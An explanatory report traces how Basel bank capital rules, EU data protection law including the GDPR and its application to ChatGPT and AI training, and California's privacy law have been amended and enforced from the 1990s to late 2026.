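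Basel III followed in December 2010. Banks had entered the crisis with too much debt, too little cash and too much capital that did not absorb losses. The new accord required more common equity, which is ordinary shareholders' money, and enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress. It also added an international leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital against all assets, regardless of risk. The EU and the United States began applying the accord in January 2014 and phased in some parts until 2019.

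Banks mostly complied. At the largest American ones, common equity rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12% at the end of 2016. Some gaming continued, because the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for the most important banks, depends partly on figures from a single day at the end of the year, which banks can lower by briefly shrinking their business beforehand. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would replace some of these figures with averages over the whole year.

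The Committee completed Basel III in December 2017. Supervisors had found that banks' models gave very different results for similar assets, so the new text restricted the models and added an output floor. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The new rules were originally due to take effect in January 2022, but the Committee delayed them by a year during the pandemic.

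| Revision | Agreed | In force in the EU | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accord, full 8% | July 1988 | January 1993 | End of 1992 |
| Market-risk amendment | January 1996 | 2000 | January 1998 |
| Basel II | June 2004 | January 2007 | April 2008, first official use in 2014 |
| Emergency changes | July 2009 | End of 2011 | January 2013 |
| Basel III | December 2010 | January 2014 | January 2014 |
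| Completion of Basel III | December 2017 | January 2025, except market risk | Not in force in early December 2026 |

The EU applied Basel II, the emergency changes and most of the 2017 text before the United States did, even though it had to pass legislation each time. The American agencies had delegated power to act without Congress, but they had to agree among themselves first.

### The costs of amending so often

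The best-known critique is *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), by Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog catches a frisbee by following a simple rule: run so that the angle of gaze to the disc stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators facing uncertainty also do better with simple rules. The first accord was 30 pages long, Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616. The number of risk categories for a large bank's loans had grown from about seven to more than 200,000. Extrapolating from a consultancy's figures, they estimated that Basel III would require more than 70,000 new full-time compliance jobs in Europe.

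Haldane and Madouros were more worried that detailed risk weights, tuned to past losses, would fail on new ones. According to Banking Day's *Fewer and simple regulatory ratios floated by BoE's Haldane*, Haldane warned of "an over-reliance on probably unreliable models". To test this, he and Madouros studied about 100 international banks, each with assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006, and compared those that failed or needed rescue with those that survived. The survivors had clearly higher leverage ratios, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different.

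The result depends on which banks are in the sample. When Haldane and Madouros looked at the thousands of American banks with insured deposits, most of them small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Large banks emphasized the finding about the leverage ratio, and their association, The Clearing House, reported a similar one in *TCH Publishes Research Note on Shortcoming of the Leverage Ratio* (2016). *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, an American Banker opinion piece on the same test, says the sample was the 8,000 American banks that existed at the end of 2006, 400 of which had failed by 2011. In that sample, banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail.

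The association's explanation is that banks game simple ratios too. If a bank needs the same capital for 100 of government bonds as for 100 of risky loans, it will be tempted by the loans, which pay more. American banks had faced a leverage ratio long before the crisis, but it counted only assets on the balance sheet, so moving loans to a vehicle also reduced the capital this ratio required.

For large banks, though, other research supports Haldane and Madouros. Aikman et al., in work that began with the Bank of England paper *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2014), found that leverage and other simple indicators often predicted failure better than complex ones among large banks in several countries. These tests provide little evidence about Basel II itself, because no major country had started to apply it by the end of 2006 and the risk-weighted ratios in the samples came from the 1988 accord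 as amended. The results suggest that rough risk weights worked for small lenders with ordinary loans and failed for large banks that could restructure their assets around them. That is a reason to require both risk-weighted and leverage ratios, as Basel III does, although this adds another calculation.

Besides adding complexity, repeated amendment has made more work for banks. Banks prepared for new market-risk rules that the Committee published in 2016, but the Committee revised the rules in 2019, before most countries had applied them. The largest American banks still calculate their risk-based requirements twice, once with standard weights and once with the models introduced by Basel II, because regulators added the second calculation without removing the first.

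Leaving a rule unchanged can also cause problems. Many American bank rules apply above a fixed dollar amount, and as prices rise they cover banks that regulators never meant to include. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, complained that some thresholds have not changed in four decades. The Federal Reserve is working on a proposal to adjust them every five years, which would keep a law's scope steady without anyone having to amend it.

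### The United States and the 2017 standards

In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the three agencies proposed rules to apply the 2017 standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They estimated that the rules would raise common equity requirements by 16%. Banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements, and argued that it would make loans more expensive. The law firm Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Congress and Federal Reserve governors as well as the industry, and notes that the plan differed significantly from the Basel text. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's then vice chair for supervision outlined a version that would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest banks, but the agencies never adopted it.

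The direction reversed after the change of administration. On 19 March 2026 the agencies issued new proposals, and R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) notes that these rescinded the 2023 plan. The largest banks would make one risk-based calculation instead of two. Common equity requirements would fall by 4.8% at the largest banks and 7.8% at small ones, according to *监管松绑，华尔街迎来重大利好* (2026) in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国基金报. The article also reports the rating agency Fitch's warning that this change, together with looser stress tests and leverage rules, could gradually wear down banks' buffers. The agencies say in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) that capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis.

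Countries have thus applied the same agreement differently. Giannetti (2026) describes US policy as moving toward capital relief and the British version as broadly neutral, while the EU version raises requirements for many large banks. The agreement did not stop a national regulator from using an amendment to loosen its rules.

One part of the American package would tighten capital rules. Silicon Valley Bank had large unrealized losses on bonds, which the rules let banks of its size leave out of their capital. The proposal would make banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most such gains and losses, phased in over five years. Regulators saw this gap in March 2023 and would begin to close it in 2027 at the earliest.

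Older rules stayed in force through all these negotiations, so delay never left banks without a capital requirement. American banks have had to meet the 2013 requirements throughout the dispute over the 2017 standards, just as they had to meet the amended 1988 accord while the agencies argued about Basel II. By 2007, however, the largest banks had spent years learning to avoid the 1988 accord's requirements.

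Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). The Federal Reserve's board then scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026). The proposal for the largest banks has a five-year transition. If that starts in 2027, the 2017 standards will apply in full in the United States in about 2032, more than 14 years after the Committee agreed on them.

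## European data protection law since 1995: broad definitions and slow revision

Bank regulators kept amending the Basel rules partly because the rules named particular kinds of asset and banks kept finding ways around those categories. The EU's data protection law avoided that problem by using definitions that don't mention any technology. Legislators have rewritten the law once since 1995. Courts and regulators have applied it to search engines, social networks and chatbots without changing the text, though enforcement has gone much less well.

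### The 1995 directive and search engines

The Data Protection Directive of October 1995 gave each member state three years to pass a matching national law. The directive defined personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and processing as any operation on such data, from collection to erasure. Most of the duties fell on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

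The duties were broad too. A controller had to collect data for a stated purpose, keep no more than it needed and have one of six legal grounds for using it. Consent is the best known. Another, legitimate interest, lets a company use data without asking people first if it needs the data for a good reason and their rights do not outweigh its interest. Much of the current argument about AI training is over this ground.

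Google did not exist in 1995. In 2010 a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, complained that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over debts he had long settled. Spain's data protection authority ordered Google to remove the links, and Google went to court. In *Google Spain* (May 2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine processes personal data when it collects, stores and organises what others have published, and that Google is the controller. The searches ran from outside Spain, but the court held that EU law applied because Google had a Spanish subsidiary that sold advertising. People could then ask a search engine to drop outdated or irrelevant links about them, unless the public had a stronger interest in finding them. Google received about 250,000 requests in the first year.

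The court departed from the opinion of its adviser on the case, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen. He had argued in 2013 that Google was generally not the controller of data on other people's pages, and that judges should be restrained in applying such wide definitions to situations the legislature never foresaw. The court went further in 2016, when it held that even a website visitor's changing internet address can be personal data if the site's operator has a legal way to learn who the visitor is. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection was becoming "the law of everything", with duties too heavy to apply to all the information the definition now covered.

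### Replacing the directive, 2012 to 2018

By 2012 the main complaints were about differences between national laws and about penalties. In January 2014 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150,000 over its privacy policy. This was the maximum French law allowed, and Google's annual revenue was above $50 billion.

The Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments, and the member states did not agree on their own position until June 2015. The institutions reached a deal that December, adopted the law in April 2016 and set 25 May 2018 as the application date. The process took six years and four months, including two years for companies to prepare. The directive stayed in force throughout, and *Google Spain* was decided under it during the negotiations, so the public lost no protection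 in the meantime.

The GDPR kept the 1995 definitions almost unchanged and added a few examples of what can identify a person, such as location data. It applied directly in every member state and also covered companies outside the EU that offered goods or services to people there or monitored their behaviour. Fines could now reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. A review clause requires the Commission to report every four years. In its 2020 and 2024 reports, the Commission concentrated on enforcement and did not call for changes to the definitions.

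### Lead authorities and late fines

On the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb, an Austrian campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that people who must accept a company's terms or stop using its service have not freely consented.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU establishment. For most of the large American technology companies that is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them objects and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute.

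The complaint against Google moved quickly because the CNIL found that Google's Irish office did not make the decisions at issue. France could therefore act alone and fined Google €50 million within eight months. The complaints against Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland, which circulated draft decisions only in October 2021. The Irish authority accepted the companies' main legal argument, that they needed no consent because personalised advertising was part of their contract with users. It proposed a fine of at most €36 million for Facebook. The board overruled it in December 2022, and Ireland then fined the two services €390 million in total, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

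| Company | Authority | Announced | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France | January 2019 | €50 million | Consent to personalised advertising |
| Twitter | Ireland | December 2020 | €450,000 | Late report of a data breach |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | July 2021 | €746 million | Targeted advertising |
| WhatsApp | Ireland | September 2021 | €225 million | Information given to users |
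| Instagram | Ireland | September 2022 | €405 million | Children's data |
| Facebook and Instagram | Ireland | January 2023 | €390 million | Legal ground for personalised advertising |
| Meta (Facebook) | Ireland | May 2023 | €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the United States |

Companies were still disputing some of these fines years later. WhatsApp challenged the board's part in its fine, and in February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on whether companies can contest the board's binding decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

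These cases took so long mostly because of procedure. National rules differed on what makes a complaint admissible and when the parties can see the file, and there was no common deadline for a draft decision. In July 2023 the Commission proposed a separate regulation on cross-border cases, which Parliament and the Council adopted in November 2025. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 in complex cases. Under those limits, Ireland's draft on Facebook would have been due by about August 2020 at the latest, 14 months before it appeared. The regulation does not change the GDPR's scope or companies' duties, yet it will apply only from April 2027, almost four years after the Commission proposed it.

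### The ePrivacy Regulation, 2017 to 2025

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, protects the confidentiality of communications and of people's devices. A 2009 amendment added the consent rule that led to banners about cookies, the small files that websites store on a device, often to track its user. The directive covered telephone companies but not messaging apps, which hardly existed when legislators wrote it.

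In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to cover messaging apps and newer kinds of tracking, and meant it to apply from the same day as the GDPR. Parliament settled its position that October, but the member states did not settle theirs until February 2021. The negotiations that followed stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement and newer technology and laws had made the text outdated.

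The 2002 directive applied for all eight years, and in that time it came to cover messaging apps without being amended. It took its definition of a communications service from EU telecoms law, and a 2018 telecoms law widened that definition with effect from December 2020. WhatsApp and similar services then had to follow the directive's confidentiality rules. As a result, companies could no longer scan private messages for images of child abuse without legal risk, and legislators had to pass a temporary exception in July 2021. A borrowed definition keeps a law up to date without amendment, but it can change the law's scope in ways that legislators do not notice in time.

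Regulators also found the old ePrivacy Directive easier to enforce than the GDPR, because it has no lead-authority system. The CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies in December 2020, and France's highest administrative court upheld both fines in 2022. Regulators could still enforce the law without an update, but the legal status of newer forms of tracking remained unclear and people kept clicking on cookie banners.

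### Italy's action against ChatGPT

The first major test of the GDPR on generative AI came on 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, used emergency powers under the GDPR to temporarily ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Legislators had agreed on the regulation before products of this kind existed.

The order worked quickly. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and the Garante allowed the service to return in late April after the company met several conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists a more visible privacy policy and a form that lets EU citizens refuse the use of their data in training. Chiara (2025) adds that OpenAI named legitimate interest as its legal ground for training and wrote an assessment to support it. Cross-Border Data Forum judges that the company would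 not have done any of this voluntarily.

The penalty came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly because the company had not identified a legal ground before it trained its models, had told people too little and had no system to check users' ages. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, annulled the whole decision.

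The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned the Garante's authority to act, and did not consider whether the company had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian ban, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The Garante had opened its penalty case about three weeks earlier. It argued that it could still punish violations completed before 15 February, and it sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a pending case passes to the lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The judge added that separating completed from continuing violations would leave companies and authorities unsure who was in charge.

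*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and argues that it opens an enforcement gap for the period when companies launched their AI products. The judge's rule has the advantage of stopping two authorities from claiming the same violation, but it lets a company move a case to another regulator by setting up an office during the investigation. The Cross-Border Data Forum noted in March 2026 that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, so the annulment left none in place.

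Other regulators also got results without fines. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024, the same authority took X to the Irish High Court over the use of posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to permanently stop using the disputed posts. The GDPR's broad scope let regulators step in early, but these agreements set no precedent that binds other companies.

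### The December 2024 opinion on AI models

The Irish authority also asked the European Data Protection Board how the GDPR applies to AI models in general, and the board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The board had about three and a half months to answer.

A finished model may itself contain personal data. It stores numerical parameters rather than documents, but users can sometimes get it to reproduce text about real people. The European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary use, is insignificant. Authorities judge this case by case, and a developer that claims its model is outside the GDPR must be able to show why.

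The board also accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interest. A company that wants to train a chatbot on public posts, for example, needs a lawful and specific purpose, must consider whether less personal data would achieve the same result, and must weigh its interest against the rights of the people who wrote the posts or appear in them. The balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect and on safeguards such as a chance to object before training starts. If a developer trains a model unlawfully, authorities can impose remedies up to erasing the model. Another company that deploys the model may have to check how the developer trained it, but if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers its later use.

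The 1995 definitions still worked for large AI models, and regulators could issue guidance within months on how to apply them. But the opinion left open what probability of extraction counts as insignificant and whether any particular company's balance of interests is acceptable.

### The 2025 proposal to reopen the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus" package, which also included the AI Act amendments that Parliament adopted separately in June 2026. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the package is meant to cut compliance costs, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029.

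The biggest change was to the definition of personal data. If a hospital replaces patients' names with codes (pseudonymisation), keeps the key and sends the records to a research company, the records remain personal data for the hospital, which can still identify the patients. Under the proposal, they would not be personal data for the research company if it had no realistic means of identifying anyone. The Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a case about an EU banking agency in September 2025, and the Commission presented its text as a clarification. A new Article 41a would also have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for a given company.

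Two other changes dealt with AI directly. Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Article 9 restricts the use of sensitive data such as health records or political opinions, and a new exception would cover such data when it turns up incidentally in AI training.

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports these changes. It blames an enforcement culture that accepts no real limit on what counts as personal data, and argues that a different definition alone might not have changed that culture. It therefore values Article 41a, which gave the power of interpretation to someone other than the data protection board. It also supports both AI provisions. The argument has some force, because the board's opinion leaves a developer to make its own assessment and wait for a regulator to dispute it.

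The data protection authorities objected most to the new definition. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in March, Latvia warned that an exception for AI alone would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, which had allowed the law to cover search engines and chatbots. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that a special rule on legitimate interest could create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. The GDPR already lets developers rely on legitimate interest, but only if their case for it is good enough.

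Critics also object to reopening the law at all. In its *Ranking* (2026), noyb graded more than 1,000 amendments by members of Parliament and concluded that lobby groups had taken over a project officially about simplification. noyb campaigns against the package and did the grading itself, so its scores are not neutral. It also found that almost every member had proposed changes in both directions. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage (Turki, 2026) reports that the Commission skipped a full impact assessment, and describes a study in which a trade union institute expects workers' data rights to suffer. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, supports simplification in principle but finds that only a few provisions achieve it and that more would work against the Commission's own aims.

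The member states removed much of the proposal. A February 2026 draft dropped the new definition and the Commission's power over pseudonymisation, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed these changes. In April the member states also opposed Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Business groups were unhappy, and the Swedish employers' federation complained in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states were retreating from simplification.

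Revision became possible again after Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the position lets companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, and that people would keep the right to object. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that it also allows the use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI, with added safeguards. This exception would change more than the wording on legitimate interest, because companies now have few lawful ways to use sensitive data without explicit consent, while the data protection board had already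 largely accepted legitimate interest as a basis for AI training in 2024.

The member states also rejected the Commission's plan for browsers to pass on a user's choice about tracking to every website. They preferred to keep the ePrivacy Directive, which the Commission had tried to replace in 2017, and amend it again to exempt more cookies from consent.

Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, 15 months after the proposal, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Until those negotiations finish, the GDPR applies in full, and a company that trains a model on Europeans' data still has to justify its own balancing of interests under the 2024 opinion.

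## California's privacy law since 2018: amendment during enforcement

California has changed its privacy law repeatedly, whereas EU legislators left the GDPR's definitions alone for years. State legislators amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) twice before it took effect, voters then rewrote much of it, and a new agency has added rules since. The state has been able to enforce some version of the law since July 2020.

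### A law passed in a week

Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, paid for a ballot measure on data privacy that had enough signatures by June 2018 to go to voters in November. California's legislature cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure allows it, so legislators and technology companies had good reason to prefer a bill, and they announced one on 21 June. The measure would stay on the ballot unless the governor signed the bill by 28 June (McMeley and Mushahwar, *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, 2018). Both houses passed it unanimously hours before the deadline, Governor Jerry Brown signed it, and Mactaggart withdrew the measure. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Major Online Privacy Bill Becomes Law After Whirlwind Week* (2018) reported that the bill had "next-to-no vetting or legislative debate".

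The Act let Californians find out what data a larger business held about them, have it deleted and tell the business to stop selling it. Unlike the GDPR, it generally lets a company collect and sell an adult's data without a legal ground until that person objects.

Everyone involved expected changes, and IAPP (2018) described that prospect as the trade-off Mactaggart's group accepted when it gave up the ballot measure. The first amendments, in September 2018, gave the attorney general six more months, until July 2020, to write regulations. They also barred enforcement until July 2020 or six months after the regulations were final, whichever came first. A second set, in October 2019, excluded most data about employees and job applicants from the Act for a year. Later amendments extended the exclusion until January 2023.

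The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect on 1 January 2020. The attorney general could enforce it from 1 July, although the regulations did not take effect until August. At first, a company that fixed a violation within 30 days of a warning paid no penalty. The attorney general's office said in July 2021 that three quarters of the companies it had warned had done so, which helps explain why the first penalty came only in August 2022.

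### Proposition 24 and its one-way clause

Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020, arguing that companies would keep pressing legislators to weaken the Act. Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, passed that November with 56% of the vote. It gave people the right to correct data about them and to limit the use of sensitive data, such as precise location or religious belief. Companies could keep and use only the data they reasonably needed, and they lost the automatic 30-day chance to escape a penalty by fixing a violation. The measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, to write regulations and enforce the law alongside the attorney general. Most of these changes applied from January 2023.

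Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend the Act by a simple majority, but only to further the Act's purpose and intent. A 2024 bill on brain data shows how this one-way clause works. Companies had begun to sell headbands and other devices that record brain activity, which the Act's list of sensitive data did not mention. *SB 1223* added "neural data", meaning information from measuring a person's nervous system, to the list and declared that the change furthered the purposes of the 2020 measure. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2025, less than a year after its introduction.

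SB 1223 only widened the law, so it fitted the clause easily. A bill that narrows the law is harder to judge, because the purposes of Proposition 24 include strengthening privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation". If legislators excused small companies from deletion requests, supporters could say the exemption gave attention to business, and opponents could say it weakened privacy. Opponents could also cite another of the measure's principles, which favors efficiency for business only where privacy does not suffer.

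A declaration like the one in SB 1223 does not settle such a dispute, because courts make the final decision. In *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court applied a similar clause in a ballot measure on insurance and struck down an amendment exempting one kind of insurance. But it also said that courts should uphold an amendment if it furthers the measure's purposes on any reasonable reading, which gives legislators considerable room. The clause does not require the state to widen the law either. Newsom vetoed AB 1949, a 2024 bill on data about under-18s that carried the same declaration.

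### The dispute over late regulations

Proposition 24 required the new agency to adopt regulations in 15 areas by 1 July 2022 and allowed enforcement of the new provisions from 1 July 2023. The agency published its first proposals a week after the 2022 deadline. Its first regulations became final on 29 March 2023 and covered 12 areas, leaving out cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions.

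The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day. It argued that voters had intended to give companies a year between final rules and enforcement. According to CalChamber Alert's *Sac Court* (2023), it complained that the state should not enforce a law against businesses that do not yet know the rules. On 30 June 2023, the day before enforcement was due to begin, the Sacramento Superior Court largely agreed. It barred the agency from enforcing any new regulation until a year after that regulation became final, which meant 29 March 2024 for the first set.

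Californians still had privacy protections under the order. Proposition 24 kept the 2018 Act's provisions enforceable until their replacements became enforceable, and the court did the same for the attorney general's older regulations. The order applied only to regulations, so the new rights in the statute became enforceable in July 2023 as planned. Companies still had to stop selling the data of anyone who objected, but they had an extra year before the agency could penalize them for breaking the new regulations.

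The California Court of Appeal reversed the order on 9 February 2024. It held in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court* (2024) that the lower court had disregarded a clear enforcement date and substituted a schedule that was not in the law. The judges accepted that the agency had missed its deadline, but noted that the Chamber had waited nine months to sue over it. The reversal brought enforcement forward by only seven weeks. It mattered more for later regulations, which the agency could now enforce with no waiting period, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Reinstates CPPA Enforcement Authority* (2024).

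### Rules on automated decisions

One of the three unfinished areas was automated decision-making, the agency's main route to regulating AI. Voters had asked for rules on it two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agency published a first draft in November 2023 and began formal rulemaking a year later.

The 2024 draft covered software that substantially helped a person make a decision as well as software that replaced the person. It also covered advertising based on what people did on a company's own site and the training of certain AI systems on personal data. Businesses and their associations wrote 90% of the comments the agency received before it held listening sessions around the state, according to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules* (2025). In its comments, CalChamber (2025) cited the passage in Proposition 24 about business and innovation, using one of the measure's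 purposes to argue against the agency the measure had created.

The board began cutting back its draft AI rules in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) reported that Mactaggart, by then a board member, warned that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties". Newsom urged the agency in a letter that month to avoid "areas beyond its mandate". The next draft no longer covered behavioral advertising or used the term "artificial intelligence". The chair, Jennifer Urban, said the agency had "cut to the bone". IAPP reports that board members wanted to leave the legislature room to write a general AI law.

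The final rules apply when software replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions, meaning those about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. If a landlord's software rejects everyone below a certain score, the rules cover it. If a leasing agent considers the score along with the rest of the application and can overrule it, they probably do not. CalMatters reports the objection that companies could escape the rules by calling a tool advisory. The agency will have to check whether a person really makes the decision, which is difficult from outside the company.

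The board adopted the package unanimously in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved it in September. California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) sets out when the duties begin:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Start risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| Follow the rules on automated decisions | 1 January 2027 |
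| Send the agency a summary of risk assessments | 1 April 2028 |
| Certify a first cybersecurity audit | 1 April 2028, 2029 or 2030, with the largest companies first |

From January 2027, companies must tell people before they use such software, explain its use on request and usually offer a way to opt out or to appeal to a human. By then, more than six years will have passed since the vote, about as long as the GDPR took from proposal to application, so delegating the rules to an agency was not fast. California's legislature passed its law on the most advanced AI models in the same month that the agency's rules were approved, although work on that subject had started years after work on the rules.

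The legislature did worse than the agency on automated decisions, though. Bills on the subject failed in 2023 and 2024, but the agency adopted rules, even if it cut them back first. Much of the delay also came before the formal process, while the new agency was hiring staff and writing its first 12 sets of rules. Once the formal process began, approval took ten months. State law requires an agency to start again if it doesn't finish within a year. That deadline probably sped up approval, though it also gave the board a reason to accept cuts.

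### The cost of compliance

Companies complained mainly about expense. The agency itself estimated that the 2024 package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, including $2.1 billion for cybersecurity audits and $0.8 billion for automated decisions. Another $0.4 billion was for updating regulations that companies already followed, the most direct evidence here of the cost of amendment itself. CMC (2024), commenting for the business side, called the estimate too low because it counted only staff and contractors' time and ignored how consumers and businesses would react to the rules.

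The narrower draft cut total first-year compliance costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The cost of the automated-decision rules fell from $834 million to $143 million. CalMatters reports that staff expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall outside the narrower rules, so most of the saving came from covering fewer businesses rather than from making compliance cheaper.

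All these figures are forecasts, not measurements of what companies spent. The estimates of benefits need at least as much caution. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) predicted that the original package would reduce losses from cybercrime by $1.5 billion in its first year and $66.3 billion in 2036, but those savings have little to do with automated decisions. The agency could not find the data to put a value on consumers' gains, such as less discrimination, so only the costs were quantified in the debate over automated decisions.

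### Penalties since 2022

The main penalties under the Act are these:

| Announced | Company | Enforcer | Penalty | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | Attorney general | $1.2 million | Ignored requests to stop selling data |
| June 2024 | Tilting Point | Attorney general | $500,000 | Children's data in a mobile game |
| March 2025 | Honda | CalPrivacy | $632,500 | Made it too hard to use privacy rights |
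| July 2025 | Healthline | Attorney general | $1.55 million | Failed opt-outs |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | CalPrivacy | $1.35 million | Opt-outs and privacy notices |
| October 2025 | Sling TV | Attorney general | $530,000 | Opt-outs that were hard to use |
| November 2025 | Jam City | Attorney general | $1.4 million | No opt-out in 20 of 21 games |
| February 2026 | Disney | Attorney general | $2.75 million | Opt-outs that missed some devices |
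| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | CalPrivacy | $1.1 million | Opt-outs for ticket buyers |
| May 2026 | General Motors | Attorney general and district attorneys | $12.75 million | Sale of driving and location data |
| October 2026 | Lyft | Attorney general | $1.8 million | No opt-out in the app |
| November 2026 | FedEx | CalPrivacy | $2.975 million | Shared data with advertisers |
| November 2026 | Hertz | CalPrivacy | $1.55 million | Ignored opt-out signals |

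Enforcement lagged the Act's adoption by more than four years, from June 2018 to the Sephora settlement. By then voters had replaced part of the law that Sephora broke, though the change did not help the company. The attorney general announced only three settlements by the end of 2024. As of February 2024, CalPrivacy had not yet issued a fine under the Act (Ropes & Gray, 2024), and its first, against Honda, came 20 months after its enforcement powers began. In the first eleven months of 2026, the attorney general and CalPrivacy announced at least eight penalties. The 2023 stay cannot explain much of the slow start, because it did not apply to the older rules, which could have supported most of these cases.

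Most of the cases concern the right to opt out, which has been in the law since 2018 and which every later amendment kept or strengthened, so companies that built a working opt-out for 2020 did not have to discard it. The General Motors case instead concerns data minimization, the duty from Proposition 24 to keep only necessary data. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls it the office's first case on that duty. The company allegedly sold driving records from 2020 to 2024, but the duty applied only from 2023, and the first settlement on it came more than three years later. The office says the company made about $20 million from these sales nationwide, more than the penalty, which still needed court approval when it was announced.

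CalPrivacy has also begun ordering companies to stop certain practices. In November 2026 it told Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising companies until it could certify that it complied, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). The agency fined Filson only $217,987 because the company showed that it could not afford millions.

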